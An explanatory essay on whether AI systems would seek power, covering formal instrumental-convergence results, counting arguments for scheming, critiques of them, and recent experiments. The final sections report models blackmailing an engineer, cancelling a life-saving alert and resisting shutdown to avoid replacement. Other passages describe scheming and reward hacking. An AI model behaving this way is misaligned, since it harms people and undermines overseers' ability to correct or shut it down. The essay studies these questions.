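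Thorstad accepts that the theorem would support the stronger conclusion if AIs saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Omohundro's chess robot had a similar reason to kill the roboticist, who would otherwise keep trying to unplug it. Whether disempowering humanity would be necessary depends on what people are doing and what else the AI could try, such as hiding or making itself useful. The theorem doesn't cover any of this, because its only agent is the AI.

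His remaining objection is that relabelled goals don't show what an actual agent will do. Thorstad imagines that he could either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the four values would make some crime the best option. The same proportion favoured the robot's door, yet the extra options make him no more likely to commit a crime.

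Thorstad thinks that something similar could be true of a superintelligence. It would need far less than perfect training data, and far less than a perfect capacity for moral learning, to conclude reliably that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. Bostrom would reply that an AI could learn perfectly well what people think is right and still not care. But Thorstad doesn't have to win that argument for his objection to succeed. He needs only the point that the process that produces an agent's goals can make some arrangements vastly more likely than others, and Turner and colleagues already concede as much. (He also distinguishes between what would help a goal and what an agent will pursue, a distinction that matters more for trained systems than for the theorem.)

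### Desires drawn at random

The theorem's board game leaves out much of what a real agent would face, so philosophers have looked for results in ordinary decision theory. In *Instrumental divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow considers which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires would tend to favour. If it must choose between two certain outcomes, one in which people live and one in which they die, its desires are equally likely to favour either, so any general tendency has to come from the structure of the choice.

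Gallow finds three such tendencies. The agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that give it more choices later. He doesn't find that it generally tends to acquire resources or improve itself, which are also on Bostrom's list.

Chance can affect which option an agent prefers even when its desires are random. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that its desires give each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. All three options have the same average value, but the coin toss is best only about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. This is because the coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which tends to lie near the middle and so is less likely to be the highest of the three values. An AI might want people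 out of the way because they make outcomes less certain, but a war against them would also be a gamble.

The tendency to keep choices open is the closest to what Turner and colleagues proved. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that this tendency doesn't clearly favour disempowering humans, since doing so might close off options by leaving the AI fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also points out that an AI can prefer to keep an option without wanting to make it as secure as possible. For example, it might want to be able to build a telescope next year but see no need to guard the site with an army.

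### How much power would tempt any agent?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks the sceptics have overlooked something true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* replies partly to Gallow and partly to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney represents a situation as a tree. The agent chooses some branches, chance decides others, and the tree ends in a set of possible outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and decision theorists call such a set of probabilities a lottery. The more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more power it has.

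He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are random in a loose sense. The method of drawing them must not favour any outcome over another, must not rule out any pattern of preferences, and must almost never produce an agent indifferent to everything. Unlike in the wheel example, the values of different outcomes need not be independent.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent of this kind is more likely to choose it than the other, though it may not if it has no use for the extra lotteries. If the better position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might if it improved the chance of success at any goal, practically every such agent will choose it and will accept at least a small risk of something bad to get it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power too, because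 a living agent could do nothing, with much the same result as if it were dead, or could do something else.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it true by definition, and so uninteresting, that power is useful. Tarsney admits that these first results are elementary and that real choices will rarely meet their conditions exactly, because almost every action closes off some possibilities while opening others. He therefore looks for broader rankings of positions by power and finds some that cover more cases. But he also proves that for any complete ranking, there are choices in which some populations of random agents tend to pick the less powerful position.

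His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With one kind, the agent can rule out any single outcome, and chance picks evenly among the other three. With the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. Which is better depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
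|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily satisfied AI mainly wants protection against disaster, while a demanding one wants the means to achieve its particular goal. These are different kinds of control, and neither is simply "more power" than the other. Someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals can't predict which kind it would choose, and so can't predict its behaviour in many realistic situations.

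The problem shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position, because absolute power would let it get what it wanted and rule out what it feared. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If an AI had a good chance of gaining it, most goals would give the AI a reason to try, unless its prospects were already very good or trying meant giving up a great deal. But if AIs enter a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things, instrumental convergence may predict very little about how they will behave.

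This makes the incentive to gain power depend on the ease premise, much as the threshold calculation did. The harder it would be for an AI to take over, the weaker the formal case is.

Tarsney doesn't calculate how likely a random agent is to seek power, because that would require more assumptions about how its goals arise. He says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more informative to know how likely the AI would be to try when its chance of success was limited and failure would have severe consequences for it. Calculating that would require well-founded assumptions about both the AI's goals and the risks it would face.

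His model also leaves out AIs that are averse to seizing power in itself, as many people are. If we know nothing about an AI, such an aversion is no more likely than a liking for power, so Tarsney suspects that agents would still lean towards power on balance. This reasoning is sensible under complete ignorance, but developers will know something about systems they have trained and tested.

### Resources, and reasons compared with what?

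In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent takes whatever it can use from regions it is indifferent to. They reach this stronger conclusion about resources by assuming more. As Tarsney points out, their model has particular rules for how each region changes and how the resources spent at one step produce new ones at the next. Turner, in his explainer, calls it a big assumption that an AI's goals depend on resources at all. It is plausible for goals involving paperclips or power stations. But we can't tell from the model whether taking what humanity has would gain an AI more resources than it used up, because that depends on how hard people are to defeat.

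The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom argues that almost any AI has a reason to get more resources because doing so promotes almost any goal. Sharadin asks what "promotes" means. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this doesn't specify what the action is being compared with.

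An action might be said to promote a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin tests this with the example of Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and is certain to get it unless he does anything further, such as sending an email to ask about it. Doing nothing clearly promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. After finding similar problems with other fixed baselines, Sharadin concludes that an action can promote a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. For example, publishing a few papers promotes Artie's goal of getting tenure compared with publishing none, but not compared with publishing regularly.

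On this view, the claim that gathering enormous resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete unless it specifies an alternative for comparison. Seizing a power station may help the pi machine more than sitting idle would, but not more than buying electricity and continuing its calculation. Sharadin argues that the main rival account, which defines promotion by fit rather than probability, doesn't support the alarming conclusion either. He also suspects that any reasons AIs do have to gather such resources are very weak.

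His objection works against loose statements of instrumental convergence. It is weaker against a version that specifies the alternatives, such as the threshold calculation, which compared removing humans with leaving them alone. But a proponent of that version has to defend the comparison in each case and can't just argue that resources are generally useful.

Sharadin also points out that philosophers have used the same form of argument to reach much more optimistic conclusions. On one common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that beings with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. That reasoning could well apply to a moderately superhuman AI that still needed people to mine its copper, though not to an AI with absolute power.

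### Where killing comes in

None of the formal results proves that humans would die. One could try to reach that conclusion by counting, since almost every possible arrangement of the atoms in the solar system contains no living people. If an AI's goal ranked those arrangements at random, the top-ranked one would almost certainly contain no humans. But it would almost certainly contain no computers either, so the AI would also be working towards its own destruction. The AI would also need nearly absolute power to produce that arrangement. A simpler goal, such as making paperclips, is nothing like a random ranking, and whether it favours killing people depends on what those people are doing and what they are using.

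Conflict over power is the other way an AI could end up killing people. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. Tarsney lists the same question among those he leaves open.

Under his own definition, one agent can have power without others losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who like the same toppings and are so meek that they would go along with any suggestion. Each has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any topping by asking. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way, because one of them can then be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. An AI that wanted something people would resist would therefore have a reason to make them unable to stop it, but that doesn't necessarily require killing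 them.

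## Does a fact about most possible goals tell us what a trained AI will want?

Developers train an AI by starting with a neural network, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, and giving it tasks. After each batch of tasks, an automatic procedure called gradient descent changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the network's score. Any goals the AI ends up with come from this process rather than from a random draw, so a fact about most possible goals matters only if training leaves most of them open.

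### The counting argument

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the most careful case that training leaves an AI's goals open. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely training is to produce a schemer, his term for an AI that does well in training as a way of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and understands that developers are training it to answer questions. If it answers badly, they will keep changing it, and it may lose its interest in paperclips. So it answers well and waits for a chance to pursue paperclips. An AI that does this is called a schemer. Almost any other ambitious long-term goal, such as computing digits of pi or counting grains of sand, could lead an AI to scheme in the same way. AIs that score well without scheming have a much narrower range of goals, such as being helpful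 or getting a high score for its own sake. So among the AIs that pass, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. According to the counting argument, we should therefore expect a schemer unless we have a reason not to.

This is better than simply counting goals, because it allows for the fact that training weeds out AIs that perform badly. Hardly any arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories routinely make working cars. According to the counting argument, most of the possible AIs that remain after training has weeded out the bad performers are still dangerous.

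Carlsmith doesn't accept the inference in this strict form because it treats every AI that passes as equally likely, although schemers as a group differ from other AIs in ways that training might favour or penalise. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food he likes, it would be odd to bet ten to one that he ate Chinese last night.

An enormous ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals also wouldn't settle what a trained AI will want, because selection can be very powerful. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals (about 1 followed by 30 zeros) for every goal of another kind. If each step of training can halve the range of possible goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and he understands that training a very large model may take more than a million. He made up the ratio, and the example doesn't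 show that training would push against schemers at all.

He relies instead on a looser version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for an AI to scheme and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid them. He admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal. He estimates a chance of about 25% that an AI would be performing well in substantial part to gain power, if it is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, knows that it is in training, and has learned by the standard methods of the time on long and varied tasks. This isn't the chance of extinction, since a schemer might never get an opportunity worth taking.

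### A network that learned to add

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay for the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope estimate a chance of perhaps 0.1% or less that an AI will scheme without being trained to. They argue that the same style of counting argument would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic.

Their example is a network that other researchers trained to add numbers of up to four digits. The training set contained 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A rule that gets those 992 right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so the number of such rules is more than 430 million digits long. The share of them that gets even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Networks trained in this way do learn to solve problems they have never seen, although counting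 the rules would lead us to expect them to memorise their examples and fail at everything else.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but little better than chance on new ones. Some had parameters quite close to those of a network that did well on new examples. Ordinary training instead produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new examples.

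A reader commenting on the essay pointed out a weakness in the parody. A network that has memorised 992 sums has no basis for answering a new one. But a schemer works out the right answer because doing so serves its goal, so it will get new problems right too, whatever the goal is. The reader also argued for counting parameter settings instead of rules. Many settings can implement the same rule, and simple rules tend to have more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings would therefore correctly predict that networks learn to add. It might still predict misaligned goals, because the simplest goal is unlikely to be the one the developers intended.

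Turner takes up this reply in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The researcher Evan Hubinger, a leading proponent of counting arguments, had said that his own arguments were never about rules and had concerned settings or an idealised measure of simplicity. Turner answers that someone would then have to estimate how many of the settings that score well belong to schemers. Hubinger agrees that nobody understands neural networks well enough to make such arguments effectively. (Turner, whose theorems counted rearranged rewards, describes himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".)

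Carlsmith roughly calculates how much capacity a model could save by having a schemer's simpler goals. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or about a million parameters per concept. Leaving honesty out of the AI's goals would then save at most a millionth of its capacity. The real saving would be smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. A schemer also has to spend effort working out when to behave and when to strike, and Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning outweighs any benefit from a simpler goal.

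### Random according to what?

The deeper problem with counting, as Thorstad's Dreamland showed, is that the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If the only options are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. If you draw a random straight line from one point on a circle to another, how likely is it to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle?

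If you choose the line's two ends at random, the chance is one in three. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the chance is one in two. If you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is one in four. All three methods seem fair, and the question has no answer until someone says how to draw the line.

A defender of counting responded that almost any reasonable way of dividing up possible minds leaves friendly ones as a tiny fraction. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse that DNA could produce, most would be little more than blobs of brain, and hardly any would have legs. Yet evolution has produced plenty of animals that are cleverer than mice and have legs, because legs are useful. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process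 that favours "don't kill us" in the same way.

The two ended up closer than this suggests. The author granted that counting should provide some evidence, though less the further the count is from how developers actually train AIs. This seems about right, and it gives counting more weight than Belrose and Pope do. If friendly goals are a small part of the range that training could reach, producing them takes work, but the count doesn't show how much, or whether ordinary training already does it.

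### One behaviour, many motives

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument that doesn't depend on an exact count of possible goals. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, or have many such preferences at once. Any of these would get the barn painted, and they would lead to different behaviour only in new situations, such as when the AI became much more intelligent or gained more control over its surroundings.

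They support this with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans for one thing, passing on genes, and humans did pass them on. But what people ended up wanting was sex, food and company, and when sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, few people rushed to book appointments. Yudkowsky and Soares once asked readers online whether they would pay a dollar for a million of the following year's babies to carry one of their chromosomes. In genetic terms that is like having more than 21,000 children, yet about 49% of over 1,500 people said no. (The offer came from "a shady superbeing" and most of the respondents presumably followed Yudkowsky on Twitter, so the authors advise against taking the poll very seriously.)

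*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same online material, suggests how the mismatch arises. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct. A squirrel that understood winter and planned for it might do better, but squirrels had to survive winter long before they had brains capable of such planning, and a crude urge to bury nuts could evolve more easily. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce crude urges in AIs in a similar way. They think this may explain why chatbots flatter people. Users rewarded flattery, and helping someone looks much the same in the training data as getting that person to say you were helpful.

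Critics have found the comparison between natural selection and AI training too loose. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer something closer to an extended metaphor than an argument, with no theory that data could refute. Natural selection also couldn't test in advance how people would react to sperm banks and adjust their desires accordingly. AI developers can do this kind of testing and adjustment, at least roughly, so dog breeding may be a better comparison. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can test each generation and mostly gets them. But a scheming AI, unlike a dog, would know what its developers were looking for and could fake it.

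One small experiment supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in only a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. So training can fail to determine which goal an AI learns, and a little variety in the training levels can correct this, although here the researchers knew which two goals they needed to tell apart.

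The ambiguity remains for more capable AIs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares schemers with AIs that want whatever training rewards and AIs driven by a patchwork of habits. All three could score about equally well in training, so which one appears depends on other things, such as how simple each is. A schemer must keep checking whether good behaviour is still its best strategy. During training it always is, so the checking never changes what the schemer does and might fade as training continues.

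Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to look for a true goal underneath an AI's behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that drafts many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Although one could describe the system's inner goal as avoiding lawsuits, they would not expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers if it searched through more drafts. They would expect it to find plans that exploit errors in the second program's ratings, such as telling the staff to clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. That would be a serious failure, but it would not involve scheming. The example is a good warning against assuming that an AI will scheme to achieve whatever it uses internally to score its plans. Some AIs may still plan towards ends of their own, as people do without having a single goal written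 down anywhere in their brains.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that good behaviour in training is compatible with many motives, but it doesn't follow that those motives will be deadly. For example, an AI painter that wants approving looks needs someone to look, at least until it finds something that approves more reliably than people do.

### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge. In order of increasing strength, they are:

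1. Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence treats the fact that something would help with many goals as implying that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The fact that something would help with a goal doesn't show that an agent with that goal will pursue it, since an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one.

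The third claim is stronger still. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad says this is because most people find the idea unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

A proponent can reply that this restraint comes from values that people have and an AI might lack. That is true, but the argument then depends on the AI lacking those values, so the proponent has to show that training will fail to instil them. Thorstad calls this version the argument from misalignment: humanity will soon deploy misaligned AIs, and misaligned AIs would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

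Thorstad thinks the word "misaligned" is too broad for this argument. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. The argument requires a far more serious flaw. The AI might give much too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. Or it might value another goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at it would outweigh that harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

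An open-ended goal can easily swamp an AI's concern for people. Imagine an AI that cares about people enough to consider the disempowerment of humanity as bad as losing a trillion paperclips. At a gram each, those paperclips need only a million tonnes of steel, which the world's steelworks produce in about five hours. If ruling the world would bring the AI one extra day's worth of steel, its concern for people would not hold it back. That concern could be enough if the AI wanted only a limited number of paperclips.

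### Are the known errors big enough?

Thorstad considers two ways an AI could acquire a bad enough goal. The first is that developers reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Real cases are less dramatic. In one, an agent that lost points for every dry tomato it could see learned to put a bucket over its head.

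The second is that the AI learns the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. An agent that earned points by opening chests with keys came to value keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible in a place full of them, and then cut down every tree when moved somewhere else.

Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen and that some will go unnoticed. But he objects that no known example comes close to the scale the third claim requires, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects learned goals to become more reliable as AIs grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations.

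He is right that nobody has demonstrated an error on that scale. But a system that plays with keys and chests has no way of harming anyone, so the small scale of past accidents is only weak evidence about a moderately superhuman AI. Variety also may not fix the problem, because developers can vary almost everything about a test but can't give an AI a real chance to take over the world. A simulated chance would help only if the AI couldn't tell it was simulated.

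### What the chatbot said

Thorstad also ran a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, saying that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected his suggestion of collecting keys and leaving the chests shut.

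Language models understand the unstated conditions in a request like "cure cancer". This is decent evidence against one old account of the danger from AI, in which an AI carries out a badly worded instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people mean.

The reassuring answer Thorstad got is much weaker evidence about what an AI wants. Plenty of smokers can explain clearly why people shouldn't smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI whose stranger drives happen to line up with helpfulness would both be helpful in ordinary cases, so we could tell them apart only in unusual ones. An AI that wanted to disempower people would have given Thorstad the same answer, and he acknowledges elsewhere in the same paper that such a system would hardly tell us. One reply in a conversation is also weak evidence of what an AI would do over months of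 work with money and tools.

The model's answer is still some evidence of what it would do. If Belrose and Pope are right that an AI's goals are just patterns in its behaviour, which includes what it says, then a model that consistently rejects mass murder in conversation is somewhat less likely to commit it. The value of the test therefore depends on how likely schemers are, which the counting argument was supposed to settle.

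### Two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could surpass humans and escape their control relies on general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, but the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving given goals. Müller and Cannon hold that an agent with general intelligence can also reflect on whether its goals are worth pursuing. If so, no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true, and the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

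The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them in a paper the same year. He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument if it covers a wide enough range of tasks. Beating humanity requires skill at science, strategy and persuasion, and none of these depends on having worthwhile goals. Such an AI could still think about ethics. It could consider giving up paperclips for a nobler goal, but it would judge the change by its current goal and reject it because it would lead to fewer paperclips.

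Häggström's answer rebuts the charge that the argument is invalid, and it fits Bostrom's definition of intelligence. But it shows only that such an AI is possible. Häggström's reflective paperclip maker has one fixed goal and judges everything by it, whereas people sometimes change their minds about what matters because their values conflict. An AI that learned from vast amounts of human writing might have values that conflict just as much, and reflection could then change them for better or worse.

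### Weak, modest and short-term goals

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions whether future AIs will pursue goals as relentlessly as the argument assumes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she describes a spectrum of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It starts with a thermostat, then a better one that might also open the windows, and ends with a system that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to control the temperature. Only systems towards the far end of the spectrum have a reason to take control of everything.

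She thinks much useful work could come from the weaker end. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of reflexes of the form "if in the hallway, move north", without ever looking for new and strange ways to do it. Omohundro expected an AI to correct its inconsistencies over time, but this robot has no reflex that would make it start. Even a system that tried might correct one preference and end up just as inconsistent. Buyers may also prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

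The obvious reply is that some customers will want an AI to do more than tidy a house. A company that asks an AI to run a business or develop a drug wants it to find methods nobody has thought of, and a list of reflexes won't do that. Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to deliberately train AIs to pursue long-term results. Grace doesn't deny that these incentives exist, but she argues that nobody has measured how strong they are or how much goal-directedness a disaster would take. She also says that humans may not be very goal-directed, yet are already goal-directed enough to be alarming.

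Grace's second objection is that an AI's values could be wrong and still be close enough. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. If training gives an AI values within the human range, the result might be no worse than leaving the future to other people. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that repeats one pleasant moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

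The comparison with faces is persuasive about learning, but less so about what happens when a powerful AI acts on what it has learned. A face generator aims for a typical face, while an AI pursuing a goal looks for the option that scores highest, which may be an unusual one where its model of human values is wrong. Belrose and Pope's hospital system failed this way when it searched through so many plans that it found one the rating program wrongly scored highly. Grace's objection is therefore stronger if AIs are also weakly goal-directed, because a system that doesn't push its goals to extremes is less likely to choose options where those goals go wrong. She also grants that a schemer's values could be arbitrarily far from those its developers intended.

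Her third objection is that taking over the world is a long project, so an AI has a reason to attempt it only if it cares about the distant future. Similarly, someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the afternoon raising money for better chess lessons. Humans plan years ahead but seldom a hundred years, and she doubts that anyone would gain much by building an AI that planned that far ahead.

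How much protection this could give depends on how quickly an AI's concern for future results fades. Suppose, for illustration, that taking over takes a year and the AI's concern halves every week. A result a year away would then count for about one part in 4.5 quadrillion of what an immediate one would, so the AI would not wait a year even for a trillionfold increase in its success. If its concern halved every year instead, the later result would still count for half as much as an immediate one, and the protection would almost disappear.

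A short-term goal also doesn't guarantee safety. Carlsmith notes that an AI that cares only about its reward for the present task might still try to escape or seize control to get that reward, especially if the task is long. The faster an AI could take over, the less it would need to care about the long term to have a reason to try.

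## Do AI systems built so far act as the argument predicts?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models will do harm when doing so helps them achieve an ordinary goal. Most of the tests use agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files or send emails. Agents also caused real incidents in 2026, including one in which several hundred of them attacked another company.

A case supports the incentive premise if an AI did something harmful because it helped achieve a goal that had nothing to do with harm. If someone told the AI to do it, the case shows only obedience. The AI might also have misunderstood its instructions, thought it was playing a game, or imitated the many stories in which a threatened computer turns on its owners. The most useful experiments therefore change one thing at a time. If an AI stops a harmful behavior when that behavior no longer serves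 its goal, the goal was probably the reason for the behavior.

Even a clear case would support only part of the premise. If an AI blackmails an engineer to avoid being replaced, that does not show that most goals favour killing everyone. None of the AIs in these experiments and incidents tried to remove humanity, as both supporters and critics of the argument would expect. The threshold calculation implies that an AI with almost no chance of defeating humanity normally does better by leaving people alone, whatever its goals.

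### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic tested 16 models, its own and its competitors', in fictional workplaces. In one, the model reads a company's emails, which show that the company is about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision is having an affair.

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that five AI models blackmailed the engineer without being told to. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

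In another scenario, an executive planned to replace the model and had an agenda that conflicted with the model's goal. The model was able to cancel an emergency alert that could save the executive's life. Most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death. Of all the tests, this one comes closest to what the incentive premise describes, because removing a person served a goal that had nothing to do with killing.

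Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and designed the scenarios so that the models had to choose between failure and harm. In a real job, an agent could usually object or ask someone else. The experiment shows that models can find a harmful way to avoid failure and will often take it, but it can't show how often they would face such a choice in real use.

### Refusing to switch off

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran a simpler test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes its fullest version, in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

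An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade varied the instruction's wording and position.

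Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice comes as a surprise | 7% |
| The instructions warn that a notice may come and say to comply | 84% |
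| The instructions add that complying matters more than the maths | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means being wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

They counted even a pause to save work as disobedience, so the 93% of failures in the first version were not all sabotage. The model's written reasoning also suggested confusion. In 89% of the cases where it disobeyed despite the warning, that reasoning included the question of whether the notice was part of the challenge. The clearer instructions also ended all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs.

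Live Science reports that Palisade thinks neither unclear instructions nor survival behaviour can be the whole explanation. Palisade has a point about the instructions, because one prompt required the model to allow shutdown even if it had not completed the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that models might have a mild preference for survival, but they argue that this test can't measure it because small changes in wording affect the results so much.

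In the comments on their post, people debated what the results mean for instrumental convergence. One commenter argued that a model that obeys a clear order may still have worked out that survival helps with its task, but gives the order priority. The commenter added that developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. Someone replied that if models take their goals from instructions, developers can also give them limits in plain language. This did not reassure the commenter, who said an AI could get a new goal in every session and still work out each time that staying switched on would help.

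Both sides accept that the models resisted shutdown because it would have stopped them from finishing the maths. This is a very small example of Bostrom's reason for expecting an AI to want to survive. The reason was also weak, since a clear sentence outweighed it in every model the DeepMind team tested.

Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe, and that the evidence comes from one study of one task. He also thinks Palisade's results for the models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This reading is a little generous to the models, because those that resisted most often were the most capable, and they needed a special instruction to stop resisting.

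In one version of Anthropic's experiment, the model had no explicit goal and its replacement had exactly the same priorities, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. This is harder to explain as a means to a goal, because an AI that cared only about its goal would have little reason to mind a replacement that shared it. Some models expressed doubt that the replacement shared their priorities, and others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

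### Acting out a story

*Teaching Claude Why*, a later Anthropic investigation by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), concludes that Claude behaved this way mainly because of a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When Claude was placed in an office with tools and a crisis, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting huge amounts of text. It treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

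One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about how Claude should behave and on made-up stories about AIs behaving well, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The kind of example used in training mattered too. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set worked equally well, even though in those examples a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

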